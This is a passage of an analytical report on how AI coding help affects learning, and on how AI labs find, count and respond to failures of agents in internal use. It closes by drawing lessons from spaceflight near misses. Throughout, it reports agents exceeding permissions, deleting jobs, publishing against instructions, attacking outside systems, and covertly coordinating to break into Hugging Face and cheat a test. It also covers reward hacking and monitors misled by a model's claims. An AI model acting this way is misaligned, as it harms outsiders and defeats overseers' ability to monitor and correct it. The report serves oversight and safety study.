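*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

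The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so the average person without AI did better than roughly three-quarters of the people with it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

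The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a reviewer probably needs most. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and had to work out the fixes themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the group without AI learned more.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
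|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

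People who asked the assistant only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI. However, the groups were very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. The trial does not prove that a company could raise everyone's score by telling them to ask more questions.

The trial lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less participation from the user. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research through an Anthropic fellowship, so the company supported a study with an awkward result for its own product.

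Trials with students point in a similar direction. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and 26 without it scored 69%. Afterwards, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the others. The AI group also did worse on a retention test, and the gap was the same 48 hours later because they had learned less to begin with, not forgotten faster. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial in which unrestricted use of GPT-4 improved about 1,000 high-school students' results in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

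Other trials found no loss, or even a gain. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 69 children and teenagers learned Python. Those with AI did far better than the others during training and about as well as them on a test without AI. In another trial, of 95 undergraduates studying construction engineering, students who used AI with a structured method for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides. Students who used AI without guidance gained almost nothing.

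AI may not help reviewers understand unfamiliar code. In the experiment in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), it did not improve comprehension, and people responded more slowly after losing access to it. Many participants scored near the maximum, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

All these trials are about learning something new. They support the worry about junior staff and unfamiliar systems, but do not show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

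### Fewer questions between colleagues

People also learn by asking colleagues, and AI has changed that for some staff. One Anthropic employee reported asking more questions than before but taking 80% to 90% of them to Claude. If that person used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 20 in total, with 85% going to Claude, colleagues now get three. About half of the staff interviewed in 2025 said that collaboration in their teams had not changed.

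At OpenAI, office hours and a main help channel have become quieter. One team stopped holding office hours to work on other improvements to its systems, according to OpenAI. Experts get time back, and researchers don't have to wait for the next session to find out why an experiment crashed.

A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Shen and Tamkin did not compare help from AI with help from a colleague, so we cannot tell from their trial whether the engineer was right that junior staff learned faster.

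Asking a colleague for help can benefit people other than the asker, and some of that benefit is lost when the question goes to an AI system instead. An engineer who hears the same question from five colleagues learns that a tool is confusing, and an answer in a shared channel can help everyone who reads it. A colleague may also notice that someone is solving the wrong problem. One Anthropic employee said that small favours used to create "a little mutual awareness" between people, while asking Claude creates none.

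For routine problems, a faster answer from AI is probably worth more than the lost conversation with a colleague. This is less true for questions of judgement. One employee who depended on their team 80% less than before called the remaining 20% "crucial". But routine questions may be how new employees get to know the people who can help with difficult ones, and a company would not notice that loss for some time.

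### What an organisation can do, and what it costs

The developers in Murphy-Hill's study found it most useful when their organisation provided enough support and resources for review, moved more of the burden to code authors, and directed reviewers' attention to what mattered most. For instance, an author might have to split up a large change and explain it before anyone else reads it. This slows authors down but stops them from submitting code they do not understand.

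Directing reviewers' attention can make a big difference. The team with 120 changes a week and 20 hours for review could spend half an hour on each of the 30 riskiest changes and three minutes on each of the other 90, which totals 19.5 hours. But the team might choose the wrong 30. The one-line change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic looked low-risk, so it makes sense to let an automated reviewer move changes into the group that gets half an hour each.

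At Anthropic's prices, automated review of all 120 changes would cost $1,800 to $3,000 a week. Adding a reviewer from another developer would cost more and might mean showing private code to a competitor. The results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that a weaker reviewer should comment on code but not rewrite it.

Practising without AI takes little time by comparison. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand even when they know Claude could do it. In the earlier example, delegating a task saved 22 minutes, so doing one such task by hand each week would add less than 1% to a 40-hour week. A rule requiring this might be hard to enforce, though. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

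Asking the model to explain its code also takes little time. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who did this after getting the code took four and a half minutes longer than those who only had the AI write it. To replace some of the lost mentoring, a senior and a junior engineer could spend an hour a week reviewing an agent's change together. That would take 2.5% of each person's week, and the senior engineer usually has less time to spare.

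### Signs that checking has become a formality

The simplest warning sign is an approval that arrives faster than anyone could have read the change. Another is that people approve whatever the automated reviewer has passed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on their tool a serious risk, because teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. A company can check for this by counting the problems people raise that the automated reviewer missed. If there are almost none, either the tool misses very little or people have stopped looking.

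It is also a bad sign when authors cannot explain their own changes. In the survey Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Some 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

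Code that does well in review but fails in use points to the same problem. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a New Relic survey in which technology leaders rated AI code above their own staff's. Most teams often released AI code without checking it line by line, and it caused nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as human code that colleagues had reviewed. New Relic sells software for monitoring programs in operation, so it benefits from the conclusion that review is not enough. By contrast, OpenAI reports that fewer of its own merged changes have needed later bug fixes since it introduced its reviewer.

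A company can measure its human reviewers directly by planting bugs in proposed changes, as Song did with AI reviewers. It would need to remove any missed bugs before merging the code. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted bugs in a month, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 21 percentage points. That is too rough to reveal a small decline, but it would show whether reviewers were catching most of the bugs or hardly any. Preparing the bugs takes time, and reviewers may resent the test. Planting some bugs in changes that the automated reviewer has already passed would also show whether people still read those changes.

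## Finding failures in internal use and acting on them

Code review only covers the code a model submits. An agent can also fail while producing that code, for instance by exceeding its permissions to finish a task, and the code may still look fine. To find such failures, a company has to monitor what its models do during real work. It then has to decide whether to keep using them while it looks for a fix.

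### Why real use reveals failures that tests miss

Real tasks often last much longer than tests. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something unwanted in each hour of work, a 20-hour session is about 20 times as risky as a one-hour test. The hourly risk may also grow during a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so an agent might stay within a limit in the first hour and break it in the tenth.

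A model doing real work also has real permissions. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing clusters, apparently by accident. To catch this in advance, testers would have needed a realistic copy of a cluster full of other people's jobs.

Instructions can also conflict, because an agent gets them from files and web pages as well as from its user. OpenAI had a model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was supposed to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and went outside its limits to do so.

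A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's main protection against this is monitoring staff use, because staff give the model real work and there is no test to recognise. But staff rarely try to provoke bad behaviour, so their requests are less varied and less hostile than a good tester's.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure if it is too small. Let p be the chance of a failure in one session and n the number of sessions. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

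1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions. A 500-session test will miss it 95% of the time. In 50,000 internal sessions, it has a 99% chance of occurring at least once. But if staff notice only one occurrence in five, the chance that the company learns about the failure falls to 63%.

| Sessions | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance that staff notice at least one |
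|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99% | 63% |
| 500,000 | 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A clean test result is weak evidence against rare failures. If 500 sessions pass without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 167. At that rate, 50,000 sessions would contain about 300 failures.

These figures assume that sessions are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. In practice, failures can cluster. Anthropic found seven test runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and four were runs of the same test that attacked the same target. If the failure in the example always came in groups of five, 50,000 sessions would contain one group on average. The chance of at least one failure would drop to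 63%, and the chance of staff noticing one to 49%.

The calculation also assumes that the test includes the situations in which the model fails. If an agent misbehaves only when it uses a particular tool, and the testers left that tool out, running more sessions will not reveal the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) distinguishes this problem from one of scale. Even when the test inputs match real use, a company can miss failures because real use often involves many times more requests than the test.

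One remedy is to estimate the risk of rare failures before any occur. Testers score how close the model came to failing on each input, for example by the probability of a harmful answer, and use the highest scores to predict the worst case across many more requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If the model's scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecast based on common inputs will work. Testers can include more of the inputs likely to cause failures, but provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

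A company can also replay real requests. It takes past conversations, removes the old model's answers from some point onwards, and has the new model continue. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that private records of real use, which only developers have, predicted a model's behaviour after release substantially better than WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

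Replaying requests can still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old requests may also be a poor test of a more capable model, because people will ask it to do things they never asked of the previous model. The replay in Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the model's most concerning behaviour.

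### Noticing a failure

The assumption that staff notice one failure in five is invented, and the real share probably varies a lot by type of failure. An engineer will soon notice a missing file, but may never find out that an agent looked through a colleague's files.

Anthropic uses automated monitors as well as staff reports to find problems. In its April 2026 risk report, the company said it used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read records of most agent sessions after they ended. The monitors flagged roughly 1% of these records. An automatic filter then removed common false alarms, and researchers reviewed about 50 records a week by hand.

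To test part of this process, Anthropic mixed five records of staged misbehaviour into a day of normal use, and four reached the researchers. If the process catches four failures in five, the chance of learning about the one-in-10,000 failure within 50,000 sessions rises from 63% to 98%. But with only five cases, the true catch rate could be from about 28% to 99%, and at 28% the chance would be 76%.

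The filter also threw away some real failures. The monitors flagged both incidents in which Mythos Preview deleted jobs, but neither reached the researchers through this process. Anthropic thinks this was because the filter focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. That choice is understandable when people can read only 50 records a week, but a company may then have evidence of a failure without knowing that the failure happened.

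A model's own account of its actions can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on past incidents. These monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and they treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

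A company can take months to find a failure in records it already has. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents of unauthorised access. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

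Some failures may not occur in staff use at all. In one exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to add faults to code, but only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. The company's monitoring detected the problem, but its audit did not. Normal internal use would not have revealed it either, because staff were not using models in the way that triggered it, although a new tool could quickly lead them to do so.

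### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's account of a pause in 2026 shows what a company can do once it notices a problem. The model involved was built to work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI announced that it had disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some staff had limited, monitored access to the model.

The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, while this one often kept trying. In the NanoGPT case, it spent an hour on an obstacle that had made earlier models give up. In another case, each step could look acceptable on its own, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time.

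OpenAI paused access to the model. It then used the failures to build new evaluations and trained the model further, including on retaining instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be breaking a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

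Giving this decision to the user makes sense because the user knows what the task was supposed to involve. But the user also wants the task finished, and someone who has dismissed several false alarms may dismiss the next alert without looking. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, and then restored limited access.

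The replay is encouraging but weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share that the safeguards caught. If they had caught 18 out of 20, for example, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. OpenAI also could not reconstruct the original conditions exactly, and models behave somewhat randomly, so the model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour. When it behaved well, the replay did not test whether the monitor would have caught the failure.

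OpenAI could also replay only the failures it already knew about. Any failures that staff missed may have been harder to spot, and the new monitor might miss them too. OpenAI does not say whether it set any cases aside while designing the monitor. If it designed the monitor around the same cases it later replayed, the result will overstate how well the monitor performs on new ones.

The company also rated the severity of these cases itself. In one case it rated as low severity, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine. The result was minor because the command timed out before it ran, but an outside reviewer might have given more weight to what could have happened.

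By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious breach of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on the number of sessions, which it did not publish. If there were 5,000 sessions and OpenAI would have noticed any serious breach, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,700 sessions. If it had only a one-in-five chance of noticing each breach, it could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 330.

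After the Hugging Face incident that July, OpenAI paused some research uses of its frontier models and reviewed each one before allowing it again, which it says caused great cost and delay. In September it paused training, the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links that pause to an internal research model that had left a restricted training environment. The July safeguards were designed for staff sessions and the September failure happened in training, so it does not prove that those safeguards failed. But a company that protects one way of using a model may leave another exposed.

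### Turning a failure into a test

An incident-derived evaluation is a test built from a failure seen in real use. A company takes the record of the session, recreates the situation that led to the failure, and runs the model on it many times. This makes a rare failure much easier to study. A model that fails once in 10,000 normal sessions might fail in about 20 of 100 runs from the recreated situation. Engineers can then change the model and see whether that number drops.

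OpenAI says that when its models improved on tests of this kind, they also behaved more safely in real use, but it gives no figures. Safer behaviour in real use is the result that matters, because a model trained on the test itself may learn to handle only that one situation.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping three sets of material apart. Engineers check possible fixes with a simple test that recreates the failure, but they train the model on different tasks. They also keep the company's monitoring and audits out of training so these can provide a more independent check at the end.

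The company followed this approach after early staff use of Mythos Preview. It added training tasks that tempted the model to take more access than permitted, go beyond its assignment, or destroy things to get around an obstacle or clean up afterwards. It penalised the model for doing any of these. Some tasks began after the damage was done, to train the model to disclose the damage and avoid making it worse. The company didn't reward the model for finishing the work, because that could have encouraged it to misbehave less noticeably.

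Anthropic did not copy the situations in which staff had seen the failures into training, so any improvement in those situations would mean that the model had learned something more general. All the severe incidents of this kind involved versions that predated some of the most effective training changes. This suggests that the changes helped, although the later versions had presumably been used less by the time Anthropic reported this in April.

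Anthropic later built tests from failures in its security evaluations, where models had attacked real systems while trying to solve an exercise. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. One of the new tests used such an exercise, and in it Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

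This looks like a large improvement, but its size is uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. They might behave better on a real system, or they might wrongly decide that it was simulated, as the earlier models had. A test based on one model's failure also tends to make that model look especially bad. Mythos 5.1 could do better on this test and still have a different, undiscovered weakness.

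A company has to choose which failures to investigate thoroughly. At Anthropic, staff report strange behaviour in the company's chat system and decide how far to investigate. They are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. As of April, Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations found causes and fixes.

### Anthropic reverses part of a training run

A company can sometimes undo a problem by discarding part of a model's training instead of correcting it with more training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026.

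The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. Each task comes with an environment, which includes the tools the model can use and the rules for scoring its attempts. If those rules are flawed, the model can learn to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

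Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Some training tasks mentioned one, and the model had carried the habit over to tasks that didn't. It was also adding too many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, changed the training environments, and resumed training.

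The loss was only three days because Anthropic spotted the problem early. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, it had not detected a tendency to reward hack until late in training. These signs appeared in the training run, not in everyday use by staff. But a habit that the company misses in training can later turn up when its engineers use the model.

The reversal did not fix the process that had let flawed tasks into training. By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. An automatic system flagged suspicious ones, but people had to judge each flag and could not keep up. Code review had run into the same difficulty.

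Anthropic also found that some scoring programs could see the model's private reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic estimated that the error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training attempts. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic had noticed a smaller error of this kind in Opus 4.6, and argues that the company should have reworked its process then. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic corrected that error without fixing the conditions that allowed it, and a different error later had the same effect.

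In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, some because they allowed reward hacking and others because they were broken or misconfigured. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass it before returning to training. Environments and rewards must now follow a common specification, with technical protections against exposing the model's reasoning to scoring.

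To find out how much harm such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments, all chosen because models could cheat in them. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to much worse behaviour. It does not show how much the flawed environments affected Mythos Preview, because such environments were a minority of Anthropic's normal training.

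The new process has faults too. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. The automatic system also misses some flawed environments, so no reviewer sees them.

### Limited use as a way to learn

OpenAI concludes from its pause that limited internal use is the right place to discover failures that tests miss. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so some failures will first appear in real use. If the company gives only some staff access and monitors what happens, it can stop early, learn from the failure and improve the safeguards before giving more people access.

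The one-in-10,000 failure would occur about five times in 50,000 internal sessions. If the company released the model and customers ran a million sessions a day, it would occur about 100 times on the first day. Staff also know whom to tell about a failure, and the company can withdraw the model while disrupting only its own business.

Limited use still means accepting some failures. If a company notices one occurrence in five, a failure will have happened five times on average by the time anyone notices it. If the company notices four in five, the average falls to 1.25. Whether five occurrences are acceptable depends on the harm each one does, so a company could accept five deleted files to learn about a failure, but not five attacks on outside systems.

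The main objection is that the effects of internal use can reach people outside the company. When OpenAI's model published its NanoGPT results, the company quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite the model's work, and together they cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One participant, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7, found the submission during an outside company's evaluation, used the idea and credited it.

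In this case outsiders benefited, and the loss was mainly OpenAI's. But the company could not take the information back, and it would have had the same problem if the model had published private data or a way to attack other people's software. A company can limit who uses a model without limiting who might be harmed by it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such incidents were like a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight and falling on people who weren't passengers.

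People outside the company also have little chance to protect themselves. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the NanoGPT incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, OpenAI publicised the same model's mathematical achievement without mentioning the misbehaviour.

The objection does not show that companies should rely on tests instead. The NanoGPT incident happened during an internal evaluation, although OpenAI describes it as part of what it learned from internal use, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests. A model needs limits that hold even when it behaves badly, both in testing and in internal use.

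A company could begin internal use with every connection to the outside world blocked. This would protect outsiders, but it would also remove some of the real permissions that make internal use informative. The company could then open connections gradually, starting with those where a mistake is easy to reverse. It would allow publishing to a public site late, because other people can copy whatever appears there.

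OpenAI's argument also depends on companies being willing to stop. No law required OpenAI to pause its model, and an employee quoted by Transformer called it a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so hurt its research. The later pauses also suggest that companies are willing to stop. But outsiders mostly learn about the failures that companies choose to disclose, and cannot tell how often a company saw a problem and carried on. In a September letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not said how many times its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year, despite being asked.

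## How failures change an organisation's understanding and the risk it accepts

A company can fix a failure and still draw the wrong lesson from it. If an agent breaks a limit but does no harm, staff may watch the next model more closely, or they may decide such failures are survivable and watch it less. Researchers who study organisations have found both effects, mostly in spaceflight and aviation, where serious accidents are rare and investigators keep detailed records.

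### Failures that teach

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied attempts to launch rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, using each organisation's earlier successes and failures to predict whether its next launch would fail. Earlier failures reduced the chance of failure more than earlier successes did, and what organisations learned from failures also faded more slowly. One likely reason is that engineers who lose a rocket know that something they believed was wrong and have to find out what, whereas a successful launch gives them no cause to doubt their beliefs.

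The study was observational, so other things may have contributed, such as the extra money or closer supervision an organisation may get after losing a rocket. Launch failures are obvious, while an AI agent can misbehave without anyone noticing. A rocket design can stay in service for decades, which keeps old lessons useful, but an AI company may replace a model within months.

Few organisations have enough serious failures to study them statistically. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), an essay by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes how organisations make up for this lack of cases. They can examine one event in great detail and from several points of view, study accidents that nearly happened, or imagine ones that might. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, for example, an airline can get much of the information it would get from a collision, without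 the deaths. The essay relies on examples and reports no new measurements.

March and his co-authors note that a near miss supports opposite lessons. When a pilot avoids a collision, the airline learns both that collisions are a real danger and that its pilots can avoid them. They also point out that an explanation everyone in an organisation shares may still be wrong. After a failure, managers usually want agreement quickly, which can end the search for causes too soon.

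### Survived failures that breed tolerance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather and let hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used official records and interviews to reconstruct how engineers had judged those seals in the years before the launch.

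After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found for the first time that hot gas had damaged a seal, which the design did not allow for. They investigated, concluded that the seal had a wide safety margin and that a second seal would back it up, and approved the next flight. When they found damage again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

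Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat as normal what its own standards once ruled out. She rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. The decisions had gone through NASA's formal reviews, so telling people to follow the rules would not have prevented them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that it made no sense to claim a safety margin for a seal that was never supposed to erode.

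Vaughan studied a case that had ended in disaster, so her history shows how tolerance of anomalies can grow, but not how often it leads to an accident. Other organisations may have accepted similar anomalies and been right to do so.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of the process experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of whom worked in the space industry, read one of three versions of a story about a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. The manager made the same decisions in each version. In one, the mission went well. In another, a fault appeared but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in the third the same fault ruined the mission. Participants rated the manager about as well after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and worse after the failed one.

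In another of their experiments, participants chose whether to drive a rover on Mars through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to risk the drive. The missions were invented and no real spacecraft was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a company, but its direction fits what happened at NASA.

Near misses can make people more careless or more careful, depending on how they interpret them. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost did. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found something similar outside the laboratory, in records of US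 airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after the kinds that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

### How to count a near miss

A company that has seen one harmful failure in 100 sessions might estimate the risk at 1% per session. If it then runs 200 more sessions without harm, it has one failure in 300 sessions, and its estimate falls to 0.33%. But in five of those 200 sessions, an agent did something that could have caused serious harm. If the company counts these near misses as failures, it has six in 300 sessions, and the estimate rises to 2%.

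The same record can therefore make the model look three times as safe as before or twice as dangerous. The company could also choose something in between:

| How the company counts each near miss | Failures in 300 sessions | Estimated risk per session |
|---|---|---|
| As a success | 1 | 0.33% |
| As a fifth of a failure | 2 | 0.67% |
| As two-fifths of a failure | 3 | 1% |
| As a whole failure | 6 | 2% |

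An organisation should weight a harmless failure by the chance that a similar one would cause harm. That chance is close to zero if an agent deletes files that a backup always restores, but much higher if harm was avoided only because an engineer happened to look at the screen in time. Five harmless cases are too few to establish the chance of harm, since even if 45% of such failures caused harm, the organisation would have about a 5% chance of getting through five of them unharmed.

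The decision also depends on the company's risk tolerance, the highest level of expected harm at which it will still go ahead. Suppose it has decided to stop if the risk exceeds 1%. It will carry on if it counts near misses as successes. If it counts them as failures, its estimate is 2%, and it must either stop or raise its limit, perhaps to 3%. Outsiders would see the company carry on whether it ignored the near misses or raised the limit. Ignoring them is an error about the facts, whereas raising the limit may be an open and well-reasoned decision that a more useful model justifies more risk.

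### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 happened during a test of AI hacking ability, not in everyday use by OpenAI's staff. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running without the safeguards that protect customers. Agents that were supposed to work alone shared information with each other and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to cheat on the test.

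OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two warning signs that preceded the incident. In late May, a team noticed an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by agents knocked out a shared internal service. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the messaging or understand its importance. Within days the agents had found new ways to communicate, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

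OpenAI treated the outage, a near miss, mainly as something to repair. NASA's early response to damage in the shuttle's seals was similar, but its engineers had discussed the damage at length and judged it acceptable. The people who restarted the tests at OpenAI seem not to have known what risk they were accepting. OpenAI failed to learn from the first warnings, but its account does not show that the company had grown used to them.

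OpenAI had also monitored the wrong activities. Before July, it concentrated its monitoring on staff use and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and it did not run those monitors on this test. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so that result probably benefits from hindsight.

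### What OpenAI did afterwards

A failure can change what people in a company believe, what the company says it will do, and what it does. One can change without the others. Managers may write stricter rules that nobody follows, or staff may become alarmed while the schedule stays the same.

OpenAI changed its stated policy substantially in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company said it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and had extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

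OpenAI also changed its conduct. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. These delays and the extra computing are better evidence of a change than a statement of concern. However, all the details come from OpenAI, and a two-week pause is not enough to predict how the company will behave in a year.

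OpenAI imposed further limits on 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability. It required work on Astra to move to more secure environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

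Those percentages imply that total computing fell by only about 2%. Researchers mostly used the same computers for other work. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing before the limits, the other models must have had about 293. Astra-class models then dropped to 41 and the others rose to 343, so the total went from 393 to 384.

The effect on risk depends on how much more dangerous Astra was than the other models. If a unit of computing carried the same risk on every model, total risk also fell by about 2%. If a unit used on Astra carried five times the risk of a unit used on another model, total risk fell by about 31%. Because computing shifted to other models, the limits barely slowed this part of OpenAI's research, but that does not mean they failed, since OpenAI was trying to contain only one model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum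 speed* adds that the figures come from a company that wanted its restriction to work.

The figures also cover only one week and certain reinforcement-learning workloads. Most of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements, so part of the later drop may have come from those tests ending. OpenAI imposed the August limits in response to what Astra could do, so they are not evidence of what the company learned from the Hugging Face incident.

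### The September failure

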